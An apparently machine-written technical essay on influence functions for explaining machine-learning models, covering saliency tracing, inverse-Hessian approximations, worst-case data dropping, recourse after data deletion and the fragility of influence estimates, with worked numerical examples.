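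In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) extend the correction to other models. In their logistic regression experiments on images, text and audio, the ordinary estimate typically understated the effect of removing examples, and the corrected estimate was much closer to the actual effect. The leverages in a linear regression add up to the number of weights, so the average leverage is high when a model has nearly as many weights as training examples.

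If the influence function underestimates a change in slope, it can also miss a change of sign. If the third point were (2, −3), the fitted slope would be −0.667. The influence function would predict a slope of −0.111 without that point, but refitting would still give 1.00.

### Applying it to an explanation

Let φ(θ) be any quantity that changes smoothly with the weights. By the chain rule, its influence is

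dφ/dε = −∇_θφ(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇_θL(z, θ̂)

and removing z changes it by approximately

(1/n) ∇_θφ(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇_θL(z, θ̂)

Only ∇_θφ depends on the quantity being studied, so an unusual choice of φ need not add much computing time. *Concept Influence* replaces the usual test loss with a language model's activation along a direction that represents a concept, such as evil. The paper reports that this took 1,170 seconds for 1,000 training examples, compared with 1,161 seconds for the ordinary version.

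For gradient saliency, φ is the slope ∂f/∂xᵢ. Its gradient with respect to the weights consists of the mixed derivatives ∂²f/∂θⱼ∂xᵢ, which measure how the feature's score responds to each weight. Meyer and colleagues used the size of these derivatives to bound the effect of retraining. The influence function also uses their direction, so it can estimate how much each training example contributes.

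If the background data stay fixed, a Shapley value is a weighted sum of the model's outputs at different inputs. Its gradient is then the same weighted sum of those outputs' gradients, so computing it doesn't require mixed derivatives.

A tester can use the gap between two features' scores as φ and check whether the influence function predicts that removing a training example would reverse it. A feature's rank is not a suitable φ, because it stays constant until it jumps. Saliency in a ReLU network can also jump when a small change in the weights switches a unit on or off, and the derivative does not predict this jump.

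Koh and Liang found a related problem with a support vector machine, whose loss has a sharp corner. The influence function considerably overestimated the effect of removing examples. When they calculated influence with a slightly rounded version of the loss, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.95.

### Explaining a prediction or testing an explanation

If φ is the model's output or loss at x, the influence function can serve as an explanation itself, called a data attribution. It can also measure how fragile another explanation is if φ is a feature's attribution score, because it then shows which training examples that score depends on.

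Koh and Liang give an example of the first kind. They trained a logistic regression on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. They removed 20 of the children who had not returned, and a model trained on the remaining data wrongly predicted that many children in the test set would return.

The cause wasn't obvious from the model's weights, since 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the one marking a patient as a child. But when Koh and Liang calculated each training example's influence on the loss for one misclassified child, the four remaining children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential example.

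Training examples that matter for a prediction may not matter for its explanation, and vice versa. Suppose a lender fits a linear model to 100 past applicants using income (x₁) and the debt-to-income ratio with its sign reversed (x₂). Both features have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.9, and the fitted model is 0.55x₁ + 0.45x₂. A new applicant at (1, 1) scores 1.00, and saliency ranks income first.

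One past applicant was at (1, −1), with a high income and heavy debts, and did better than the model predicted by 1 point. The influence function estimates that removing this person would change the weights to 0.45 and 0.55. The new applicant would still score 1.00, but the debt ratio would now rank first. (The past applicant's leverage is 0.2, so the exact weights are 0.425 and 0.575.)

The past applicant therefore has no influence on the new applicant's score but reverses the explanation. An auditor who looked only for examples that influenced the score would miss this person. The effect on the explanation is large because few past applicants combine a high income with heavy debts.

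### Tracing a saliency score to training sentences

*Pair the Dots* (Meng, Fan and colleagues, 2020) applies influence functions to saliency in text classifiers. It computes a word's saliency score by taking the gradient of the predicted label's probability with respect to the vector that represents the word in the model, and summing the gradient's components. It then calculates how each training example influences the score of the most salient word.

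They also trace the effect to individual words in the training data. To score a word, they take the influence of the original training sentence and subtract the influence of the same sentence with that word replaced by an unknown-word marker. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) attributes predictions to training pixels in a similar way. When a training photo contains both a person and a dog, the dog's pixels matter most for a test image labelled "dog", and the person's pixels matter most for one labelled "person".

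Meng and colleagues used film reviews to compare TreeLSTM, an older type of network that follows a sentence's grammatical structure, with BERT, a pretrained language model. For the test sentence "i loved it!", both models gave "loved" the highest score, and most of the training sentences responsible for that score contained "love" or "loved". However, one of the top five training sentences for TreeLSTM was about a "love story", where "love" has a different sense.

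The method also gave a plausible account of a mistake. A model misclassified a review that said the best way to enjoy the film was to lower your expectations. The most salient word in the review was "best", and one of the influential training sentences described a film as the best in recent memory. The model seemed not to distinguish "best" as praise from "best" in "the best way".

Meng and colleagues then used the scores to attack the models. They swapped words in training texts for synonyms chosen to make the most important word in a test text less salient, and retrained BERT on the altered texts. On IMDB film reviews, accuracy fell from 93.2% to 68.1% when they altered one training review per test review, and to 2.1% when they altered ten.

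These figures are less alarming than they seem. IMDB has 25,000 training reviews and 25,000 test reviews, so even one alteration per test review could affect much of the training set. Meng and colleagues also didn't report the effect of random synonym swaps, so we can't tell how much of the damage came from choosing words by influence.

Lower accuracy shows that the model's predictions changed, but it does not measure how accurately the method predicts changes in saliency. None of the experiments compares the predicted change in a word's saliency with the actual change after retraining. Until someone compares the two, the retrieved sentences are best treated as possible sources of an explanation.

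### Two related tests with retraining

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) did retrain their models, but they studied a component inside the model, the induction head, instead of a saliency score. An induction head helps a language model continue repeated patterns. If the text has contained "A B" and "A" appears again, the head makes "B" more likely. Chen et al. used a measure of this behaviour as φ and calculated how training samples influenced it in small Pythia models.

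They left out the most influential samples, at most 10% of the total, during the period when these heads usually form. The heads developed more slowly, while repeating the samples made the heads develop faster. Leaving out or repeating the same number of random samples had little effect. However, the heads eventually reached similar scores with or without the influential samples, so the influence scores were better at predicting how quickly the behaviour would appear than whether it would appear.

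Artelt and Hammer (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Training Samples on Explanations*, studied recourse without influence functions. During training, they recorded how each example's update changed the average cost of recourse, using the gap between the model's two class scores as a substitute that takes less computation. They then removed the examples that had raised this cost most and retrained the model.

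This reduced the average cost in almost all the tests on diabetes and credit data. Removing the examples that contributed most to accuracy often increased the cost. As in the income example, the training data that shape an explanation can differ from the data that matter most for predictions.

### Approximating the inverse Hessian

A model with p weights has a Hessian with p² entries, and inverting it takes roughly p³ operations. Koh and Liang's digit classifier had 7,840 weights, so its Hessian had about 61 million entries. The Hessian of a model with 8 billion weights has about 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries.

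One way to avoid this is to solve Hs = ∇_θφ for the vector s without constructing H. Multiplying H by a vector takes about as long as computing a gradient. LiSSA starts with s = ∇_θφ and repeatedly replaces it with ∇_θφ + (I − H)s. With a single weight, H = 0.5 and ∇_θφ = 1, the values of s are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching the correct answer of 2. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) notes that LiSSA often takes thousands of steps in practice.

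The dot product of s and a training example's gradient, divided by n, estimates the effect of removing that example. Each explanation score requires its own s, which can be reused for every training example.

The main alternative replaces H with the simpler Gauss–Newton matrix G, which leaves out the network's own curvature and has no negative eigenvalues. Damping, which adds a small multiple of the identity matrix, λI, makes G invertible. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) then treats each layer separately and builds its part of G from two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this reduces a trillion entries to two million.

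EK-FAC corrects K-FAC's eigenvalues, which Hong and colleagues found were K-FAC's largest source of error in tests on small networks that classified digits. Better approximations of the Hessian also consistently gave better influence scores in those tests. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used EK-FAC on language models with up to 52 billion weights.

Storage is another obstacle, because a single training example's gradient takes up 16 GB for a model with 8 billion weights. In *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) keep only the most informative directions and store little more than a plus or minus sign for each. Their method used less than 16 KB per example and remained competitive with other compression methods that used over 100 times as much, on models with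 up to 32 billion weights.

Damping can be a particular problem for explanations when the model's features are correlated. In the lender's model, H has an eigenvalue of 1.9 in the direction (1, 1) and only 0.1 in the direction (1, −1), which shifts weight between income and the debt ratio. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* set λ to a tenth of the average eigenvalue in each layer, which would be 0.1 here. Damping by this amount reduces estimated changes along (1, 1) by 5% but halves those along (1, −1).

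The predicted weights after removing the past applicant would then both be 0.50, although refitting puts the debt ratio clearly first. To check whether the order of two correlated features depends on a few training examples, an auditor should therefore repeat the calculation with a smaller λ.

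## Can removing a few training examples overturn an explanation?

Removing one of the 100 past applicants from the lender's training data was enough to move the debt ratio above income in the model's ranking. With thousands of training examples, changing an explanation usually requires removing a group, and there are far too many groups to try. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2021) point out in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* that there are more than a billion ways to remove 4 examples from 400. At one second per refit, trying them all would take over 33 years.

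### Adding up influences

Their shortcut, the approximate maximum influence perturbation, uses influence functions to pick out the group most likely to overturn a conclusion.

1. Choose a quantity φ and an amount Δ so that the conclusion changes once φ rises by Δ. If the conclusion is that a coefficient of 0.3 is positive, φ is minus the coefficient and Δ is 0.3.
2. For each training example i, use the influence function to estimate dᵢ, the change in φ from removing that example.
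3. Sort these estimates and add up the largest until the total exceeds Δ. If this takes M of the n examples, the estimated share needed to overturn the conclusion is M/n.
4. Remove those M examples and refit the model.

Sorting is enough to find the worst group because the approximation treats the effects as additive, so that group consists of the examples with the largest individual effects. The last step, refitting the model, involves no approximation. If the refitted model reverses the conclusion, removing a group that small can reverse it, even if the influence estimates were inaccurate.

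Broderick and colleagues applied this to well-known economics studies. One study of Progresa, a Mexican programme that gave cash to poor households, had found that their better-off neighbours also consumed more. In the last survey period, the estimated effect on the neighbours was 21.5, with a standard error of 9.4. Dropping three households lowered the estimate to 16.3 and the standard error to 8.9, so the effect was no longer significant at the 5% level. The paper gives the sample as about 10,000 households, though its percentages imply that only about 4,300 of them were better-off neighbours.

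The change was small. The estimate fell from 2.3 standard errors above zero to 1.8, just below the significance cut-off of 1.96. Reversing its sign required removing 30 households. The effect on the poor households themselves was much more robust, and making it insignificant required 435 removals. The original researchers had already excluded neighbours with very high consumption, so removing outliers did not prevent this sensitivity.

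### The sign or rank of a feature

A coefficient in a linear model is also an explanation, so the same steps show how many examples determine its sign. For other models, φ can be a feature's attribution score.

To test a ranking, let φ be the lower-ranked feature's score minus the higher-ranked one's, and let Δ be the current gap. For the lender's model, 0.55x₁ + 0.45x₂ with a correlation of 0.9, the gap is 0.10. Removing a past applicant with inputs x₁ and x₂ and residual r closes it by about

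dᵢ = 10(x₁ − x₂)r / n

The applicants who keep income ranked first are therefore those with unusual combinations of income and debt whose outcomes the model predicted badly. Suppose the lender has 10,000 past applicants, the features and residuals are normally distributed, and the residuals have a standard deviation of 1. Adding up the largest effects shows that removing about 50 applicants, or 0.5%, would put the debt ratio first.

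To check whether any other feature could replace income as the top-ranked feature, an auditor would repeat the calculation for each one and report the smallest group of training examples.

### What refitting catches and misses

Refitting the model can show that the approximation overstated the effect of removing data. In the Progresa study, the approximation also identified groups of neighbours whose removal was predicted to produce a significant effect of the opposite sign. The refitted estimates did change sign in all three survey periods, but none was significant.

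The approximation failed more badly for a model of how much the effect of small loans varied between countries. Broderick and colleagues chose 0.5% of the data to remove so as to make one measure of this variation as small as possible. The approximation predicted that the measure would fall from −2.3 to −4.1 on a log scale, but it rose to −0.15 when the model was refitted. They attribute such errors to quantities near a boundary, which here is zero because a variance can't be negative. A global importance score based on absolute values can't be negative either, so I would be wary of predictions for features with little importance.

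Refitting can't catch a group that the approximation didn't select. Suppose we fit y = wx to 1,000 points at x = 1 or −1, which on their own have a best-fit slope of −0.5, plus two distant points at (100, 100) and (100, 70).

| Points removed | Fitted slope |
|---|---|
| None | 0.79 |
| (100, 100) | 0.59 |
| (100, 70) | 0.86 |
| Both | −0.50 |

Two of the 1,002 points, (100, 100) and (100, 70), determine the sign of the slope. The fitted line passes between them, so removing (100, 70) alone makes the slope steeper, and the approximation would never select that point to lower the slope. It would select (100, 100) and perhaps a few ordinary points. The refitted slope would still be about 0.59, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the sign was robust.

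Statisticians call this masking, because one outlier hides the effect of another. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) shows that such failures can occur in realistic data that nobody arranged to deceive the method, even in regressions with a single feature. Small, distant clumps of points caused failures, as did single points with extreme leverage and a small residual. Broderick also co-wrote this paper.

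Only a simple greedy search passed all their tests. It removes the most influential point, refits the model, recalculates every point's effect and repeats. In the example, it would first remove (100, 100). The line would then drop below (100, 70), so the search would remove that point next and find the reversal. It could still miss a group of points that matter only when removed together, because it evaluates only one removal at a time.

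For linear regression, the greedy search is quick because an exact formula gives the effect of removing one point. For a neural network, calculating each effect exactly would mean retraining once per example at every step. Retraining a network also needs a control, because a new random seed can reverse a ranking even when the data stay the same.

### Why this differs from a standard error

A standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary between random samples from the same population. It can be calculated from the same influences:

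standard error ≈ √(Σdᵢ²) = σ/√n

where σ² is the average of (n·dᵢ)². Bootstrap resampling estimates the same uncertainty by refitting the model many times.

Each dᵢ shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. The sum of the n squared effects also shrinks like 1/n, so the standard error falls as the data grow. Dropping a fixed share α of the examples adds up αn effects without squaring them. This sum equals σ·T, where T depends on α and the shape of the distribution, and the sum settles at a value above zero as n grows.

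If the influences are normally distributed and α is 1%, T is 0.0266, so removing the worst 1% of examples moves the estimate by about 0.0266σ. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96σ/√n on either side of the estimate. These distances are equal at about 5,400 examples. With more data, removing the worst 1% can move the estimate outside its confidence interval.

The lender's ranking shows how far apart the two measures can get.

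| Past applicants | Standard error of the gap | Gap in standard errors | Share to remove to reverse the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.045 | 2.2 | 0.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0045 | 22 | 0.5% |

With a million applicants, income almost certainly ranks first in the population the lender sampled. But the ranking could still reverse in a slightly different population that lacked the most influential 0.5%. This can happen even when nothing is wrong with the model or the data, if the gap is small compared with σ.

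Oregon used a lottery to decide who could enrol in Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. A study estimated that coverage raised the chance of reporting better than poor health by 0.099, which was 5.5 standard errors above zero. Dropping 219 people (0.94%) from the data changed the estimate to −0.030, a significant effect in the opposite direction.

The influence calculation selects the group whose removal does the most damage. Losing the same number of people at random would almost never have this effect. Broderick and colleagues suggest treating results that fail the test as less likely to apply to somewhat different populations, rather than discarding them. For an explanation, I think the test matters most when data could go missing selectively, for instance because some customers are harder to trace.

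### What the intervals for Shapley importance cover

Influence-based standard errors also give confidence intervals for feature importance, but published methods cover different quantities. *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* (Williamson and Feng, 2020) measures how much a feature could improve prediction. Let v(S) be the best predictive performance, such as R² (the share of variance explained), that any model could achieve using only the features in a set S. A feature's importance is the average increase in v when it is added to S, averaged over sets S with Shapley's weights.

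An exact calculation would require training a model on each of the 2^p subsets of the p features. Williamson and Feng instead sample subsets at random, with the number of draws roughly proportional to the number of training examples, and train one model for each distinct subset. The estimated variance for their interval is the sum of the variance from sampling the data and the variance from sampling the subsets.

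*Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) covers the average absolute and average squared SHAP scores, which are common summaries of a feature's overall importance. But these scores describe the true regression function, which gives the average outcome for people with given features, not a fitted model.

Simply averaging the squared scores of a fitted model carries over that model's errors. To reduce this bias, Whitehouse and colleagues average the following expression over pairs of people:

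s(X)² + 2s(X)(ψ(X, X′) − s(X)) + α(X′)(Y′ − μ(X′))

Here μ is the estimated regression function and s(X) is the estimated SHAP score for the first person. ψ(X, X′) is the score calculated from μ when the second person supplies the missing features, and Y′ is the second person's outcome. The middle term corrects for errors in s, and the last term corrects for errors in μ. The weight α is also estimated. For the average absolute score, they smooth the corner of the absolute value function at zero, and smooth it less as the amount of data grows.

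To see how the two quantities differ, suppose the lender's two features still have a correlation of 0.9, but the outcome exactly equals income.

| Quantity | Income | Debt ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain in R² (Williamson and Feng) | 0.595 | 0.405 |
| Average squared SHAP score (Whitehouse and colleagues) | 1 | 0 |

The debt ratio helps with prediction when income is unavailable, so it gets substantial credit in the first row. It gets none in the second because it doesn't improve the prediction once income is known.

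Neither interval applies to a feature's SHAP score for one applicant in a deployed model. A lender's model might rely heavily on the debt ratio, resulting in a large SHAP score for that feature. The score would be correct for the model and would not contradict either interval.

In the second method, the usual normal approximation fails if a feature has no effect, because all the feature's influences are then zero. Whitehouse and colleagues suggest setting a minimum value for the estimated variance, which makes the interval wider than necessary but keeps it valid.

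Correlated features are a bigger problem. SHAP combines feature values from different people, and the method's guarantee holds only if these combinations aren't too rare in real data. The paper calls this condition mild, but two normally distributed features meet it only if their correlation is below 0.5 in absolute value. The lender's two features, with a correlation of 0.9, would not. Real data are rarely exactly normal, but I wouldn't rely on the guarantee for strongly correlated features without checking the condition.

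### Deleting data after giving recourse

Training examples can also be removed at people's request, because European data protection law gives individuals a right to have their data deleted. If a company then retrains its model without those data, advice it has already given to others may no longer be valid. Pawelczyk and colleagues studied how much a few such requests could damage recourse.

Outcome instability measures the change in the model's score at the recommended point c after retraining, which shows whether someone who followed the old advice would still succeed. Action instability measures the distance between the old recommendation and a new one calculated for the retrained model.

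They looked for the worst deletions with a greedy search similar to the one Huang and colleagues favour. It removes the training example whose removal invalidates the most recommendations, updates the model and repeats, up to 14 times. The main tests used law school and home-equity data with two types of model, linear regression and a kernel model that mimics a very wide neural network. Further tests covered logistic regression, a support vector machine and a small neural network.

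The paper's main result is that deleting two training examples can invalidate up to 95% of recommendations, but the number of deletions is inconsistent across the paper. It is two in the abstract, one in the introduction, and five for linear models and roughly nine for the kernel model in the results section. All of these are tiny fractions of the data, and deleting the same number of examples at random invalidated far fewer recommendations.

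The recommendations were so fragile partly because the software stopped searching as soon as it reached a favourable decision. If the cut-off is 0.500 and every recommendation scores 0.501, a deletion that lowers these scores by 0.002 invalidates all of them, although the model has hardly changed. The 95% figure therefore largely reflects the risk of recommending changes that only just pass the cut-off.

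Pawelczyk and colleagues also tried removing the 15 most damaging examples before training. This lowered the invalidation rate by at most 6 percentage points.

### Recourse with a safety margin

A more direct remedy is to ask people to go further past the cut-off. In *Towards Bridging the Gaps between the Right to Explanation and the Right to be Forgotten*, Krishna, Ma and Lakkaraju (2023) calculate how much further, using the same influence approximation. Their method, ROCERF, finds the closest point c to the applicant's current input x that satisfies

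f(c) + (sum of the k most negative estimated effects on f(c)) ≥ δ

Here a score of zero or more is favourable. Each effect is the estimated change in f(c) from removing one training example, and δ is a small allowance for the approximation's error. Sorting the effects removes the need to retrain the model for every possible group of k deletions.

For logistic regression, Krishna and colleagues prove that the extra distance is at most proportional to k/n, where k is the number of deletions and n is the size of the dataset. The extra distance therefore approaches zero if the number of deletions stays fixed while the dataset grows, but the bound doesn't shrink if the share of people asking for deletion stays the same.

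They set k to 0.5% of the training data and compared the average distance with that of the ordinary method of Wachter and colleagues.

| Model | Dataset | Ordinary recourse | ROCERF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | German Credit | 0.82 | 1.35 |
| Logistic regression | COMPAS (bail) | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Logistic regression | Adult (census) | 1.04 | 1.14 |
| Neural network | German Credit | 1.18 | 2.76 |
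| Neural network | COMPAS (bail) | 0.97 | 3.07 |
| Neural network | Adult (census) | 1.00 | 4.06 |

For logistic regression on the two larger datasets, the safety margin required fairly small extra changes from applicants. For neural networks, applicants had to change their features two to four times as much, which could make a recommendation useless in practice.

With logistic regression, nearly all the recommendations stayed valid when Krishna and colleagues removed up to 5% of the training data. But they chose the removals at random, while the guarantee concerns the worst case. Random deletions did much less harm in the experiments of Pawelczyk and colleagues. Krishna and colleagues also set δ to zero, which left no allowance for errors in the approximation. A stricter test would choose the deletions with the greedy search and then check how many of ROCERF's recommendations stayed valid.

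## How reliable are influence functions themselves?

Influence functions rank training examples by how much they affect a prediction or an explanation. That ranking is itself an explanation, so it too can change when someone alters the input or retrains the model.

### Changing the input

Ghorbani and colleagues attacked influence functions as well as saliency maps. They took an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet and trained only its last layer on 1,000 photographs of roses and sunflowers. They then tried to change which training photographs were most influential for each of 200 test images.

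Apart from a constant factor, the influence of a training example z on the loss at a test input x is a product of two parts:

∇_θL(x, θ̂)ᵀ · H⁻¹∇_θL(z, θ̂)

Only the first part depends on x, so an attacker can calculate the second part once. The attack then shifts every pixel once, by a fixed amount, in the direction that lowers the influence of the three top-ranked training images. With a shift of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, on average only two of the five most influential images stayed in the top five.

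That result alone isn't surprising, since the attack targeted three of the five. But across all the training images, influences before and after the attack were essentially uncorrelated. Random noise of about the same size lowered the rank correlation only to 0.8. In one example, the attack made the classifier more confident in its correct label for a sunflower image, but changed the most influential training images from sunflowers to pink and red roses.

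An influence ranking can change even when saliency can't change. Suppose the lender's linear model from earlier, 0.55x₁ + 0.45x₂, was fitted to 100 past applicants whose two features have a correlation of 0.9. One was at (1, 1), another was at (1, −1), and both did 1 point better than predicted. The table gives the estimated effect of removing each of these two on a new applicant's score.

| New applicant | Score | Removing (1, 1) | Removing (1, −1) |
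|---|---|---|---|
| (1.00, 1.00) | 1.00 | −0.011 | 0 |
| (1.09, 0.89) | 1.00 | −0.010 | −0.020 |

The two new applicants have the same score and the same saliency, but a different past applicant has more influence on each one's score. Both rankings are correct. The score depends on a single weighted sum of the features, while the influences also depend on how the features differ from each other. The flower classifier's last layer works similarly but has many more features, so an attacker has many ways to change the ranking without changing the prediction.

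### Comparing estimates with retraining

A more basic check is to remove an example, retrain the network, and compare the result with the estimate. Koh and Liang found good agreement for a small convolutional network. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested whether this held for other networks, retraining each one from its existing weights as Koh and Liang had.

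They began with a tiny network and the Iris dataset of 150 flowers, for which they could calculate the Hessian exactly. The rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers lowered it too. They then tried larger networks on handwritten digits, using the 40 most influential training examples for each test image.

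| Network | Test image with the highest loss | Test image with the median loss | Highest loss, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

With 40 examples, a correlation of 0.22 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.1 to 0.5, so the differences among the larger networks could be sampling error. The fall from 0.87 to 0.22 is too large for sampling error to explain.

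In a separate test of the small convolutional network, correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image. Weight decay didn't always help. On CIFAR-10, the correlation for ResNet-18 was 0.42 with weight decay and 0.69 without it.

On ImageNet, Basu and colleagues found correlations below 0.15 for both of the test images they tried. But when they trained the same network for two more epochs without removing a photograph, the loss on one of those images changed by 0.679. Much of the change after retraining may therefore have had nothing to do with the removed photograph.

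### Was the test at fault?

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times and found no significant effect of width or depth. They attribute the earlier trends to a lack of repetition and statistical testing.

However, they changed the experiment by retraining only the network's top layer after removing an example. Fitting a classifier's top layer is a convex problem no matter how many layers lie beneath it, so this change alone could have hidden an effect of depth. Agreement still fell sharply for larger networks on handwritten digits.

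Their criticisms of the procedure are more persuasive. They show two sets of estimates that both have a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the actual effects, but only one set closely tracks the sizes of the effects. They also question retraining from existing weights. On the digits, the test loss jumped around during retraining, which suggests that the network had left the minimum where the influence function was calculated.

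Epifano and colleagues rightly conclude that the low correlations don't prove the estimates wrong, but that doesn't give an auditor a reason to trust them.

### What the estimates approximate instead

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) splits the gap between influence estimates and leave-one-out retraining into five parts.

- **Starting point:** retraining from scratch can reach a different minimum from retraining from the existing weights.
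- **Damping:** the term λI also keeps the new weights close to the old ones.
- **Unfinished training:** if the original training stopped early, retraining also continues it.
- **Linearization:** the estimate replaces a curved response with a straight line.
- **Solver error:** methods such as LiSSA only approximate the inverse.

In tests on networks for images, tabular data and text, the first three parts were much larger than the last two. Those three arise because the influence function estimates a different quantity from the one retraining measures, not because of calculation errors.

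Bae and colleagues call the answer to that question the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). If θˢ is the trained network's weights, whether or not training had finished, the PBRF for removing z is the θ that minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ Dᵢ(f(xᵢ; θ), f(xᵢ; θˢ)) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²

The first term penalises changes to the network's predictions on the training data. D is the Bregman divergence, which for an output y and a current output yˢ is

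D(y, yˢ) = L(y) − L(yˢ) − ∇L(yˢ)·(y − yˢ)

For the squared-error loss ½(y − t)², where t is the correct answer, this is ½(y − yˢ)². The network's own predictions replace the correct answers, so the current weights are already optimal before the removal. The second term decreases as the loss on z increases, which cancels the example's effect on the weights. The third term is the damping.

To see the difference, suppose a model has one weight, w, and predicts w for everyone. Nine past outcomes are 1 and the tenth is 2. The best fit is w = 1.1, but training stops early at 0.5. We then remove the tenth outcome, with no damping.

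| Method | New value of w |
|---|---|
| Retraining to the minimum | 1.00 |
| PBRF | 0.33 |
| Influence function | 0.35 |

Retraining without the tenth outcome, which is the highest, still raises w by 0.5 because the extra training raises w more than the removal lowers it. The PBRF and the influence function both correctly show that this outcome was pulling w up, but neither predicts the model that retraining would produce.

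Bae and colleagues found much the same on handwritten digits. They removed 20 random training examples one at a time and compared the estimated changes in test loss with three alternatives. The table gives the rank correlations.

| Network | Retraining from the original initial weights | Retraining from the trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
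| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is good enough for many purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* adopted it as the target for its estimates. The PBRF suits an auditor who wants to know which examples support the current model's explanation. It is less useful to a lender that will soon retrain from scratch, because it is designed to keep the new model close to the old one.

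### Predicting a distribution instead of one model

Retraining from scratch doesn't have a single correct outcome either, because each random seed gives a different model. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines an example's influence as the difference between the distributions of outcomes over training runs with and without that example. The difference can be the change in mean or variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to move to match the other.

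An example can change the spread of an explanation without changing its mean. Take the model

f(x₁, x₂) = w²x₁ + wx₂

and two training examples, (1, 0) with outcome 1 and (0, 1) with outcome 0. With squared-error loss, training minimises ½(w² − 1)² + ½w². There are two equally good solutions, w = 0.71 and w = −0.71, and the seed determines which one training finds. The slope for x₂ is w, so half the runs explain x₂ as raising the output and half as lowering it.

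The second example pulls w towards 0. Without it, the solutions are 1 and −1.

| Training data | Slope for x₂, half the runs | Slope for x₂, other half | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both examples | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Second removed, influence estimate | 1.06 | −1.06 | 0 | 1.06 |
| Second removed, actual | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

Calculating the influence separately for each run shows that removing the second example makes the runs disagree more. If we averaged the influences over many runs, the example would appear to have no effect on the explanation.

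Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a similar case in a small regression problem. The training point whose removal changed the average prediction most was not the one whose removal made predictions vary far more between runs, which changed the average only modestly. On handwritten digits, they used influence functions to choose examples whose removal should reduce the variance, and retraining confirmed that it did.

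The influence function worked reasonably well in the example above even though the loss has two minima. Mlodozeniec and colleagues explain why with unrolled differentiation, which follows the effect of removing an example through every step of training. Let r be the estimated effect on the weights so far and η the step size. Averaged over the random batches of data, each step changes r to

r − ηHr + (η/n)∇L(z, θ)

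This stops changing when Hr = (1/n)∇L(z, θ), or r = (1/n)H⁻¹∇L(z, θ), which is the influence estimate. They prove that if training settles into a local minimum and some technical conditions hold, r converges to this value, except for a component along directions in which the loss is flat. The loss doesn't have to be convex or have a unique minimum. On a dataset of concrete strength, the correlation between the two methods reached about 90% late in training.

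The result justifies training several models, shifting each one by its own influence estimate, and treating the shifted models as a sample of what retraining would give. But each shift is local, so if removing an example made more runs end at the positive solution and fewer at the negative one, the shifted models wouldn't show it. A second derivation in the paper, which doesn't follow individual training runs, doesn't cover this case either, because it assumes that the example has the same loss at every best solution.

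The same view offers another reason for the low correlations in earlier tests. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that leave-one-out retraining is noisy rather than broken. If the true effects of removing different examples have a standard deviation one-tenth as large as the variation between seeds, even a perfect estimate of those effects would have a correlation of only about 0.1 with the results of single retraining runs. Averaging 100 runs for each removed example would raise it to about 0.7. A low correlation with one run per example is therefore weak evidence against influence functions.

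### Removing groups from language models' training data

Removing many examples at once has a larger effect, which is easier to distinguish from the noise. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this with small language models of 67 million weights. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, such as agreement between subject and verb, they measured how strongly a model preferred correct sentences to incorrect ones. They then used influence functions to find the training sentences that most supported this preference.

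The researchers excluded sentences that contained the phenomenon itself, removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest (about 2.5% of the data), and retrained from scratch. As a control, they removed random sentences with the same lengths and similar word frequencies. Removing the influential sentences reduced accuracy more than removing the random ones for all 15 phenomena and all five sets of initial weights. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12.

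The effect was also specific. Removing the sentences chosen for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, but on the others by only 0.3.

This is strong evidence that influence functions can find groups of examples that matter in a neural network, even after retraining from scratch. Dai and colleagues don't claim that the scores predict the size of the effect. They also gave each retrained model the same initial weights and data order as the model that supplied the scores, so the experiment doesn't test whether one model's influential sentences matter equally to a model trained with another seed.

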